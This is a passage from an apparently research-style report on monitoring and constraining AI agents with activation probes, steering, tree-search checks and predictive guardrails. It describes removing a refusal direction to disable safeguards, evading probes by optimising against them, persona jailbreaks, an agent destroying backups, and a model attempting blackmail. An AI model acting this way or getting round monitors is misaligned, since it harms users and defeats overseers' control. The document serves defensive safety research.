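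so at least 59 cases. A limit of 10 percent needs 29. The web-agent setting had only 23 independent harmless cases, so Gao's procedure refused to set any threshold. He doesn't count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success, since a monitor that can never raise an alarm has a perfect false positive rate.

By the same formula, a limit of 0.05 percent requires about 6,000 harmless cases. A large service has far more traffic than that, but the cases have to resemble future traffic, and someone has to check that they are harmless. They also have to be independent, so a hundred commands from one session can't be counted as a hundred cases.

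Examples of real misbehaviour are much harder to find. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from as few as one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples worked better than using equal numbers of each. For the five best probes, this raised the share of spam caught at a 1 percent false positive rate by about 9 percentage points, and the share of dishonest answers by about 3. Adding positive examples written by a language model helped roughly as much as doubling the real ones, but large numbers of generated examples made the spam probes worse.

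These results make it more plausible that an operator could build a probe after a few incidents like the one at PocketOS. But spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the test sets were balanced. A handful of examples is also too few to measure how often the probe misses. If it caught all of ten held-out incidents, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent, by the same calculation that gives the 59.

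The AgentDojo result also rests on too few positive cases. Gao decided beforehand that he needed at least 40 and got 38, so he labels the evidence insufficient. With none caught out of 38, the true detection rate could still be around 9 percent. He also tested only one small agent model, one layer, and one kind of attack, on four small groups of tasks. At the 5 percent limit, every correct alarm came from the same group, a simulated Slack workspace. Gao says his results can't establish that activation monitoring fails in general. They do show that an AUROC of 0.922 isn't sufficient evidence that it works.

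### Many chances for a false alarm in one task

An agent's session gives a monitor many opportunities to be wrong. If the monitor checks each step separately, with a false positive rate of p per step and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a monitor wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless commands, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 percent after ten harmless commands and 64 percent after twenty. An agent could run that many just to free disk space. Even if the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.05 percent, a session of 100 harmless commands would have a 4.9 percent chance of a false alarm.

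Errors within a session are rarely independent. A monitor that wrongly flags commands containing "delete" may flag every command in one session and none in the next. If the false-alarm rate per step is p, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of n steps can be as low as p, or as high as n times p if no session has more than one. The operator therefore has to measure the rate per session directly. Gao did this by taking the highest score in each case before setting the threshold.

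The right unit for counting errors depends on how many attempts the service allows. At the 5 percent limit, a text-only monitor caught 36 percent of harmful AgentDojo cases when Gao counted only the first attempt at each case, compared with 5 percent when he counted all ten. The 36 percent figure is rough because the first attempts included only 14 harmful cases. Still, a service that stops after one attempt can't use a threshold or an error rate from a test that allowed ten.

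### Do activations contain anything that the text doesn't?

In one sense, activations contain nothing new. A model computes them from its input, so if O is everything the model has been given and has written so far, the activations are $A = f(O)$, where f is the frozen model. Gao points out that once O is known, A tells an observer nothing further about the outcome Y:

$$I(Y;A\mid O)=0$$

Here I is the mutual information from the earlier planning experiments, measured among cases with the same O. Any rule that uses the activations could be rewritten as a rule that uses the text, by using f to compute the activations from the text, so an ideal reader of the text would do at least as well as a probe.

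But the ideal reader may have to run the whole model to get the same result, while a probe uses a computation that the service has already done. A real text monitor is also limited by its training and size, and may not recognise a pattern that the monitored model represents clearly. So although the argument rules out secret information in the activations, a probe can still find things there that a practical monitor would miss or need far more computing to find. The argument also assumes that the monitor has all the text the model had. If the operator withholds the system prompt or the chain of thought, the activations can contain information that the monitor doesn't have.

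Whether a probe beats a practical text monitor therefore has to be tested, and the results are mixed. In Gao's high-stakes setting, adding activations to a simple text classifier raised the share of cases caught at the 5 percent limit from 38 to 64 percent. In the refusal setting, where the text monitor included forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 61 to 72 percent. Activations didn't help on AgentDojo. At the 5 percent limit, the text monitor caught two of the 38 cases and the combined monitor caught one. At 10 percent, both caught the same cases. Gao didn't give the monitors equal computing, so he doesn't claim that activations were the more compute-efficient source of information.

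Kramár and colleagues compared their probes for cyber misuse with Gemini models that read the prompt. On a weighted average of nine error rates, their selected probe scored 2.6 percent, slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.0 percent) and better than the smaller Flash Lite (3.7 percent). The probe flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts, or 7,000 per million, and Flash flagged 0.3 percent, or 3,000 per million. The probe flagged fewer harmless questions about security than Flash did (7 percent compared with 14 percent). The two worked better in combination, probably partly because of such differences.

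### Harmless requests that sound harmful

A probe may respond to the wording of a request rather than its meaning. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The probes correctly classified more than 98 percent of new prompts from the collections they were trained on, but caught at most 43 percent of the harmful prompts in two other collections, and in some cases almost none.

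To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each prompt but kept its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of these harmless prompts. Rewording the same prompts removed most of the false alarms. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections.

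The training data probably explains much of this. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and were written in different styles, so a probe could separate them by style alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) used a fairer test, in which alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless prompts. The probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best word-based classifier, so the activations provided information that the words alone did not.

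The probes lost much of that advantage on a second set of prompts by other writers, where they scored between 0.67 and 0.84 and the word classifier scored 0.64. They flagged at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions, but between 29 and 42 percent of harmless prompts written to sound harmful. If one request in a hundred were such a prompt, and a probe flagged 30 percent of them, those prompts alone would cause 3,000 false alarms per million requests.

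A text classifier's false positive rate also depends on the traffic it screens. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), the paper on Anthropic's first system of this kind, reports false positive rates of 1.5 percent on one set of chemistry questions and 26 percent on a harder set. The same detector could therefore be practical for a general chatbot but raise too many false alarms to be usable in a service for chemists.

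### When the model changes

A probe's weights fit one model's activations, which may shift when a company updates the model after release. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four safety-related categories on two small open models, updated the models in twelve ways, and tested the old probes on the new activations.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, reduced a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3 percent of cases. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, caused a drop of that size in 43 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70. Probes for personal information were affected most, and probes that distinguish unsafe requests from similar safe ones were affected least.

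A small drop in AUROC can again come with a large drop in the share of cases the alarm catches. For high-stakes probes, the median loss across all the updates was only 0.014 in AUROC, but nearly 12 percentage points in the share caught at a 1 percent false positive rate. The second figure assumes that the operator adjusts the threshold after each update. If the old threshold stays in place, the false positive rate can change as well.

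Fine-tuning usually moved the signal without destroying it. Probes retrained on the new activations typically recovered 98 percent of what had been lost. Duan also found a repair that needs no labelled examples. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a matrix that converts the new activations into the old form, and gives the converted activations to the old probe. In that test, all 111 degraded probes either regained half of their lost AUROC or got back above 0.70, which was Duan's standard for a repair. Meeting that standard doesn't establish that a probe would catch as much as before at a strict threshold. The models had 2 and 7 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for much larger ones.

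Duan's updates weren't aimed at the probes, whereas penalising a model during training whenever a probe raised an alarm would directly encourage changes in its activations. The model might stop misbehaving, or it might learn to misbehave in a way the probe doesn't detect, and the developer couldn't tell which from the probe's score. Training several models and releasing the one that sets off the fewest alarms creates a milder version of this problem. To find out whether the behaviour has changed, the developer needs evidence that wasn't used in training or selection, such as a separate probe or tests of what the model does.

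Outsiders can also evade probes by optimising against them, which is one reason McKenzie and colleagues recommend using a probe only as one layer of a larger defence.

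## Can unsafe internal states be constrained as well as detected?

Researchers can constrain some internal states, but only coarsely. Editing activations while a model runs has made models refuse more often, admit ignorance or stay in their usual role. These edits tend to change other behaviour too, and they often fail when made along the direction that a probe reads. The safeguards that companies have described in deployed products stop or hold the output when a detector is triggered, without changing the activations.

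### Three ways to edit an activation

All three edits use a direction v, a vector of length 1 that points towards some behaviour. The dot product v·h, called the component of h along v, measures how far the activation points that way. Suppose v points towards something the operator doesn't want. The serving software can add a fixed amount of v (a negative amount, in this case), remove the component, or cap it at a limit τ:

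$$\text{add: } h' = h+\alpha v \qquad \text{remove: } h' = h-(v\cdot h)\,v \qquad \text{cap: } h' = h-\max(v\cdot h-\tau,\,0)\,v$$

The table applies these formulas to two invented activations with two entries each, using v = (0.6, 0.8), α = −1 and τ = 2.5.

| Edit | Ordinary activation (2, 1), component 2 | Unusual activation (4, 2), component 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Add | (1.4, 0.2), component 1 | (3.4, 1.2), component 3 |
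| Remove | (0.8, −0.6), component 0 | (1.6, −1.2), component 0 |
| Cap | (2, 1), component 2 | (3.1, 0.8), component 2.5 |

Adding shifts both activations equally, and the unusual one still ends up above 2.5. Removing sets the component to zero everywhere, including where the model was using it for something harmless. Capping changes only the unusual activation. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses a more general edit, $h' = h+(T-v\cdot h)\,v$, which sets the component to any chosen value T and is the same as removal when T is 0.

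An operator who also runs a probe along v has to read the component before capping it. The cap limits the component to at most 2.5 in every activation, so a probe run afterward would have nothing to detect.

### Finding the direction

Researchers usually find v by subtracting one average activation from another, as they did to steer rhymes, and scaling the result to length 1. They can also use a probe's weights or a sparse autoencoder feature as v, or train v directly so that the model gives the answers they want.

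A direction can also come from the matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token the model can write. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, made a refusal direction by averaging the rows for words that open a refusal, such as "No" and "cannot", and subtracting the average of the rows for words like "The" and "Yes". Researchers still have to find a suitable layer and strength by trial, wherever the direction comes from.

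Much of the interest in safety applications comes from a 2024 result. According to Galeone and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues found that the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts gave a direction that controlled refusal. When they removed this direction from the activations, the models stopped refusing. Anyone who can edit a model's activations can therefore use the same method to disable a safeguard.

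Circuit breakers, also from 2024, build the constraint into the weights. Developers train the model so that its activations on harmful outputs no longer resemble the original model's. This needs no edits while the model runs, but an operator can't adjust the constraint's strength for a particular request.

### Keeping a model in its usual role

Researchers have tested capping as a defence against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks are instructions to play a character who would comply. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates a model's default Assistant role from such characters. They had models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as "consultant" and "ghost", and subtracted the average role-playing activation from the average activation in the default role.

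The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, points towards behaviour the operator wants, so the cap has to be a floor:

$$h' = h-\min(v\cdot h-\tau,\,0)\,v$$

Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the components in 912,000 responses. The floor had a useful effect only when they applied it at several layers at once, so they used 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

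On 1,100 persona-based jailbreak prompts, capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 percent. Combined performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall. In replayed conversations, an uncapped Llama's replies endorsed a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, while the capped version's replies identified them as signs of serious distress.

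The 60 percent is a relative reduction. Without a defence, these jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model. A 60 percent cut would lower that range to 26 to 35 percent. The researchers chose the layers and the floor by comparing results on these same tests, so the figures may slightly overstate the reduction.

The floor was close to the average activation for ordinary Assistant answers, so capping probably changes many harmless ones. The benchmarks suggest that this does little damage in English, but the floor may be badly placed for other languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the extraction for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. The model's average default activation was above the English floor in English and below it in all 30 other languages, so the cap would alter even normal behaviour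 in those languages. They measured the activations without generating capped answers, so the effect on users is unknown.

The axis also changed with the language. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.91 between the English and Spanish axes but only 0.38 between English and Swahili. Repeating the Swahili extraction gave a similarity of 0.89, so noise doesn't explain most of the gap. The evidence on refusal directions is mixed. Yoo and colleagues cite one study that found them roughly parallel across 14 languages and another in which the English refusal signal carried over only weakly to four African languages.

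Capping along this axis would probably not save the backups in the disk example. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed within their normal Assistant range throughout coding conversations. An agent that deletes the snapshots folder to be helpful is still acting as an assistant, so its activations would already be above the floor. The axis also doesn't measure harm directly. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

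### Detection without correction

A probe can detect an error that steering doesn't fix. Roy, Misra and colleagues tested this in *Detection Without Correction* (April 2026) on hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. They gave 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, and trained probes to recognise wrong answers from the activations. They then computed a direction from the difference between right and wrong answers, and added or subtracted it at one layer just before the model began to answer, using three strengths each way. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers.

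The zero result is weaker evidence against steering than it appears. The probes were poor, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, so the steering directions may have been poor too. In all five models with 410 million or more parameters, the model's confidence in its words was a better detector than the probe. The researchers edited only one token position at a time, and they say they can't tell whether the direction had no causal role or the intervention was badly tuned. They also counted only correct answers as successes, so steering a model to say "I don't know" would have counted as a failure, even though it would often be an improvement for safety.

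It seems easier to make a model admit ignorance. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters towards "unknown" on factual questions. They first asked each question repeatedly to see how often the model gave the same wrong answer. Steering raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model seldom repeated a wrong answer, but by only 2 to 5 points where it gave the same wrong answer at least four times out of five. Steering also rarely produced a correct answer, even when the model had given one in another attempt.

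The confident errors are probably more dangerous in an agent. A push towards caution might lead an agent to ask if it is unsure whether the snapshots matter, but an agent that consistently treats them as rubbish might carry on anyway.

### Why a good probe can be a poor handle

The best direction for reading a concept may include corrections for unrelated factors. Suppose the first entry of an activation rises by 1 when a statement is true, and both entries rise equally with the length of the text. A true short statement might give (6, 5) and a false long one (8, 8). The first entry alone would rank the false statement higher. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives 1 for the true statement and 0 for the false one, so (1, −1) works well as a probe direction.

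But truth changes only the first entry, so a researcher who wants to imitate its effect should add (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) would also lower the second entry, which the model may use for something else.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between these two kinds:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here Δμ is the difference between the two averages, Σ describes how the entries vary together within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that corrects heavily for unrelated variation, like (1, −1) in the example, while a very large λ gives the plain difference of averages, like (1, 0). For a fair comparison, the steering strength was adjusted so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best steering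 direction was closer to the plain difference than the best probe was.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* found a similar gap when it steered which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B obeyed. The direction that separated the cases best scored only 0.156 on the paper's measure of successful control and made the model refuse and repeat itself. An average of several probes, each trained on a different conflict, scored 0.530.

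The plain difference of averages can also fail, because a model may represent a fact without using it to decide what to do. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2-2B about real and invented places and people. From the fifth layer up, a probe could perfectly separate the real from the invented, yet steering with the difference of averages made the model refuse less and fabricate more. They attribute this to a mechanism that copies the name from the question into the answer and outweighs the signal that the name is unfamiliar.

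Rotating a detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction gave better results. The model then refused 73 percent of questions about invented things in one group and 60 percent in another, and wrongly refused 1.8 percent of questions about real things. For data formatting, a simpler behaviour, one direction was enough to detect and eliminate the unwanted format.

Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between two directions doesn't predict whether steering will work. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a probe for true and false statements. The paper breaks the probe's direction down into sparse autoencoder features and disables some of them. Disabling features chosen partly for their activity changed the model's behaviour 17.6 percent of the time, nearly three times as often as disabling those closest to the probe's direction. An operator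 therefore has to make an edit and measure its effect to know whether it works.

### What else an edit changes

Steering one behaviour usually changes many others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours each and scored the effect on 67 behaviours. Steering towards one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for steering in random directions.

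These effects aren't always symmetrical. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Developers sometimes check an edit by measuring how similar its direction is to the refusal direction. Ong and colleagues found that high similarity wasn't associated with a larger effect on refusal, so an edit that looks unrelated to refusal could still weaken it. They also developed a way to forecast side effects using only unsteered runs of the model. For the major side effects it flagged, the forecast was right 68 to 78 percent of the time about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. Developers could use it to decide what to test first, but they would still need to run the tests.

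Prompting a model may cause fewer side effects than editing its activations. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 ways of making two Gemma 2 models express a chosen concept. They combined eleven measures of side effects, including fluency, knowledge, maths, bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No method that edited activations expressed the concept more strongly than the best prompting method without causing more side effects. Stronger edits generally caused more side effects.

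The table gives some of their results for the smaller model. Relevance means how well the answer addresses what the user asked, and both measures use a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept, English / other languages | Loss of relevance, English / other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 |
| Adding the difference of averages | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 |

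In this comparison, the simple edit worked equally well in the other languages but did more than twice as much damage there. The comparison did not test how well each method works when a user argues against it. A user can try to talk a model out of a written instruction but can't switch off an edit in the serving software. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that editing may be useful in that situation.

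Over-refusal is a particular risk when an edit pushes every request towards refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several methods that try to avoid this. CAST and SafeSwitch, for example, check the activations and steer only if they detect a harmful request. AlphaSteer learns an edit designed to have little effect on harmless requests.

If a system edits only the requests that a detector flags, the detector's errors affect the outcome. A missed request gets no edit, and a false alarm changes a harmless answer without anyone being notified. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models only on the questions that their probe flagged, more correct answers were preserved. But only one of the three models kept at least 80 percent of the benefit on uncertain errors while losing at most half as many correct answers.

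### From a trait to a plan

Researchers mostly choose the strength of an edit in ordinary chat, and that strength may be wrong for an agent. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered the same models in chat and in a simulated agent with dummy tools, then compared the strengths at which each edit reached half of its full effect. The agent needed about 120 percent of the chat strength in one Llama-3.1-8B test, 62 percent with Gemma-3-12B, and 36 percent for an edit that stops Qwen2.5-7B from refusing.

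An edit that is mild in chat could therefore be strong in an agent, or the reverse. In one OLMo-2-7B test, stronger steering made the agent's output incoherent before the effect had settled. These results come from small models in an artificial setting, but they are reason enough to calibrate an edit in the product where it will run.

The interventions described above change a role, a tendency to refuse, a format or a short answer, but none constrains a multi-step plan. Pinto's agents took several steps, but he steered a general behaviour rather than the choice of steps. Suppressing a planned rhyme came closer, since it also changed words earlier in the line, but the plan covered less than one line of verse.

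To constrain a plan, researchers would have to find a representation that influences several later actions, edit it, and show that the agent no longer reaches the same outcome. Blocking one step isn't enough. If an edit stopped the agent from deleting the snapshots folder directly, the agent might move it into a temporary directory and then empty that directory. An edit could also remove something that had kept the agent safe. For example, suppressing "fake" and similar words in Claude Sonnet 4.5 led it to attempt blackmail more often.

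### Stopping the output instead

An operator can use the same internal signal without editing the model's activations. If a probe's score crosses a threshold, the software can stop the answer, withhold a command or ask a person to decide. The signal only has to predict the unwanted behaviour for this to work, even if changing the signal would not change the behaviour.

A stop triggered by a probe also has side effects that are easier to contain, because it interrupts only the harmless requests that the probe wrongly flags, whereas an always-on edit can affect every harmless request. People can also see an interruption and complain about it, but they may not notice a slightly worse answer.

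| Response | What a false alarm does | What companies have documented |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the answer | The user loses a harmless answer | Anthropic does this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a probe and a second classifier |
| Withhold a command | The agent has to wait or find another way | Claude Code's auto mode does this, but its check reads text |
| Ask a person | Someone spends time on a review | OpenAI can pause tasks in ChatGPT and Codex for the user to review, but doesn't specify whether activations are involved |
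| Edit the activations | The answer may change without notice | The companies' accounts of these safeguards don't include it, and Lu and colleagues call production use of capping an open challenge |

Stopping the output doesn't produce a better answer. Roy and colleagues suggest combining detection with abstention or with a search for reliable information. They propose reading the probe before the model writes its first word, when there is no answer yet for a confidence-based check to assess. But in their largest instruction-trained model, Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's AUROC at that point was 0.63, which is too weak to justify blocking an answer.

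In the full-disk example, withholding the command and asking the user is the most practical of these options. It would save the backups even if nobody knew how to edit the activations that led to the command, and a false alarm would mean only that the user had to answer one question about a folder that really was rubbish.

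## Can rollouts and Monte Carlo tree search be checked?

An operator that runs its own search program can read and prune every branch without access to the model's weights or activations, but making those checks reliable is harder. The checker can err on any branch, and a search for the highest score tends to end on one that the checker wrongly passed. There is also little public evidence that deployed products use tree search.

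### How the tree grows

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree in which each node is a partial plan. When it is built around a language model, the program repeats four steps until its budget runs out:

1. Selection: start at the root and move down the tree, taking the branch with the highest selection score at each level.
2. Expansion: ask the language model for possible next steps and add them as new nodes.
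3. Evaluation: estimate how good a new node is, either with a rollout or with a model trained to score partial plans.
4. Backup: carry the result back up the path and update each node's average value and number of visits.

The selection score usually comes from the UCT formula. *SYMPHONY* (2026), a paper on planning with several language models, gives it as

$$\text{UCT}(s) = \bar Q(s) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}}$$

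where $\bar Q(s)$ is the average value of node s so far, N(s) is the number of visits to it, and N(p) is the number of visits to its parent. The square root is a bonus for branches that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose an agent with a full disk compares three ways to free space and values each plan by the share of the requested space it frees. The table uses invented values and c = 1. After ten visits, the search tries compressing the logs once more and gets the same value as before.

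| Branch | Average value | Visits | UCT after 10 visits | UCT after 11 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the package cache | 0.50 | 4 | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| Delete the snapshots folder | 0.90 | 5 | 1.58 | 1.59 |
| Compress old logs | 0.30 | 1, then 2 | 1.82 | 1.39 |

The search tries the logs because it has visited that branch only once. After a second poor result, the exploration bonus shrinks and the search returns to the snapshots folder. The evaluation doesn't lower the snapshots branch's value, because the score counts gigabytes and doesn't account for backups.

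### Predicting results before acting

A chess program can play a game out to the end because it knows the rules exactly. To find out what deleting a folder would do without deleting it, a program that plans work on someone's computer can run the command on a copy of the system, called a sandbox, or use a model, called a world model, to predict the result.

Given a state s and an action a, the world model predicts the next state, and a rollout repeats this several times:

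$$\hat s_{1} = W(s_0,a_0),\qquad \hat s_{2} = W(\hat s_{1},a_1),\qquad \hat s_{3} = W(\hat s_{2},a_2)$$

In a rollout, each prediction after the first depends on an earlier one. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes RAP, a 2023 method that uses a language model inside Monte Carlo tree search. The model alternates between predicting the next state and choosing the next step.

For the snapshots branch, the world model might output "the folder is gone and 400 GB are free". A safety check can scan that sentence before any command runs. Any look-ahead inside the network would be much harder to check, because researchers would first have to find it in the activations.

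### Where a check can sit

A tree search has four natural places for a check.

| What the check examines | Use in the disk example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A proposed step | Reject a command that deletes the snapshots folder | Several harmless-looking steps can do damage together |
| A predicted state | Reject a branch that leaves the user without backups | The prediction may not mention the backups |
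| The value estimate | Track expected harm and drop branches above a limit | A limit on average harm can let through a rare disaster |
| The final action | Hold the winning command and ask the user | The check covers only the plan that the search has picked |

A rule against deleting the snapshots folder would again miss the detour through a temporary directory. A check on predicted states could catch it, because the predicted result is the same as that of a direct deletion.

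A cost limit works differently, by giving each plan two totals, one for reward r and one for harm c. The planner then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]\le H$$

π is the rule for choosing actions, γ is a number up to 1 that gives later steps less weight, and H is the most harm allowed. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) defines safe text generation with limits of this kind. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "cost value function" for the expected total harm from a given starting point. Both papers treat a language model as choosing one token at a time, but the same idea can be applied to a search tree. The program would store each node's average harm alongside its average value and skip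 any node whose average harm exceeded H.

Subtracting the cost from the reward is simpler than setting a limit on the cost, but it gives weaker protection. In *Cost-Awareness in Tree-Search LLM Planning* (2025), a plan that reaches its goal earns 100 minus its accumulated costs. This trade-off makes sense for the ordinary task costs in that paper. If an operator scored harm in the same way, a plan worth 100 with a harm of 20 would score 80 and beat a harmless plan worth 60, whereas a harm limit of 5 would rule out the harmful plan.

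Even a hard limit applies only to average harm. If losing the backups counts as a harm of 100 and a plan has a 1 percent chance of causing it, the expected harm is 1, so the plan would pass a limit of 5. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers safe planning and learning, likewise notes that two standard ways of training under a harm budget don't guarantee that any single run will be safe.

### Constraints that make the search more accurate

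Researchers have built several constrained versions of MCTS for language models, mostly to get better answers. *Leveraging Constrained Monte Carlo Tree Search to Generate Reliable Long Chain-of-Thought* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces free choice of the next step with a fixed set of prompts for understanding, planning, reflection, coding and summary. One version also has rules on their order. For example, the search can't take two coding steps in a row and must include at least one reflection step.

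With a separate model scoring its steps, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 87.1 percent on nine sets of maths problems, while a 72-billion-parameter model that wrote a single chain of thought averaged 85.4 percent. The two didn't use equal compute, since the small model explored many paths. Taking a majority vote over several answers raised the small model's score from 78.9 percent for a single answer to 83.3 percent, so much of its gain didn't require tree search.

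None of these constraints concerns harm, so a menu that allows "planning" also allows a plan to delete backups. But the menu does restrict what the search can do, and an operator could restrict an agent in the same way with a menu of permitted commands.

*Constraints-of-Thought* comes closer to a safety check. Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints-of-Thought*, have a language model turn a user's strategy into pairs, each made up of an intention and a test that a program can run. In the board game Risk, the intention might be to reinforce a border and the test might require five troops on a particular territory. The search applies the test κ before it adds a node:

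$$A_\kappa(s) = \{a \in A(s) : \kappa(a) = 1\}$$

A(s) is the set of possible actions, and only those that pass the test enter the tree. In Risk, this brought troop placements much closer to the human strategies than plain MCTS did. With GPT-5.2, the distance from the human strategies fell from 0.79 to 0.54, where 0 means identical placements. Instructing the model without any search gave a distance of 0.58, so the constraints mostly reversed the increase in distance that unconstrained search had caused.

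An operator would have to change at least three things to turn this into a safety check. One is the source of the tests. They come from the user's request, so a request to free space would produce tests that favour large deletions. A safety test has to come from somewhere else, such as the operator's rules.

If no proposed action passes, the algorithm applies a different filter and continues. That is reasonable in a board game, where a player has to make some move, but an agent about to delete files should instead stop searching and send the user a question.

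The last problem is that the final validation removes unsupported actions from the finished plan without replacing them. Alrashedy and colleagues note that this can leave a partial plan when later actions depend on earlier ones. In the disk example, a good plan might copy the snapshots to an external drive, verify the copy and delete the originals. If a validator removed the copying step because the user hadn't approved the drive, the deletion would remain. A safety validator should therefore reject the whole plan, or at least every step that depends on the removed one.

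Pruning can also leave a search with no nodes left to expand. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested a search that merges branches with similar content and permanently discards everything below the node that is merged away. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems, 1,308 of its searches with a 3-billion-parameter model ended this way. Its accuracy was 24 percent, compared with 28 percent for an MCTS method without merging. The merging was not a safety measure, but a safety filter that deletes too much would cause the same failure, and a larger search budget wouldn't help.

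### Guardrails that predict consequences

Predictive guardrails for agents are designed specifically for safety. They use a world model, as tree search does, but usually check one proposed action at a time, so most don't need a tree.

SafePred, the system built by Chen and colleagues, protects agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their example of the danger is an agent that changes a computer's main Python version to get one project running. The change solves the immediate problem but can break other software that depends on the old version. The guardrail works as follows:

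1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A language model receives the action, the current screen, the recent steps, the task and a set of written safety policies.
3. It predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, and lists any policies that the action would violate.
4. A fixed rule converts the violations into a risk score.
5. If the score is at or below a threshold, the action runs. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and tries again.

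Chen and colleagues avoid long rollouts because they consider them unreliable when screens can change unexpectedly or contain an attacker's instructions. The model describes the long-term effect in general terms instead of simulating each step.

With GPT-4o as the agent, SafePred raised the share of tasks that complied with the safety policies from 87 to 99 percent on the OS-Harm benchmark and from 55 to 98 percent on the WASP benchmark. The agent also completed more tasks. But there is little evidence on delayed harm, which is the reason for using prediction. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks involved long-term risk, and the unprotected agent already complied in 93 percent of them, so the improvement to 100 percent comes from three tasks. Most of the measured benefit was against planted instructions and other immediate risks.

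*SeerGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate a phone, and also screens the user's instruction before the agent starts. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written prediction with one from a small recurrent network, which updates a list of numbers after each step and predicts the next list. A check takes about 25 milliseconds and needs no access to the agent's own activations, but a person can no longer read the predicted state.

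DreamGuard was designed to detect risk that builds up over many steps. On SafetyDrift, the benchmark it was trained on, it stepped in before the first hazardous action in 96 percent of unsafe runs. On another benchmark, made up mostly of immediate hazards, it did so in 35 percent. The DreamGuard paper also retested SafePred on four benchmarks, where it caught only 15 to 38 percent of unsafe runs. The researchers were comparing a rival with their own system, so the exact ranking is somewhat doubtful, but SafePred scored far enough below its original results to show that they don't hold in every setting.

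*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents without predictions, agents that could ask for one, and agents whose actions a prediction could block. The study had no guardrail of its own to promote, and its results were mixed. The table shows the change, in points out of 100, when predictions could block actions. The digital tasks involve tools and rules about access to information. "Safe success" is the share of household tasks that the agent completed with its safety confirmed.

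| Agent | Safety score, digital tasks | Completion, digital tasks | Safe success, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +8.3 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | +2.7 | +0.1 | +12.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +10.1 | −8.4 | −7.1 |
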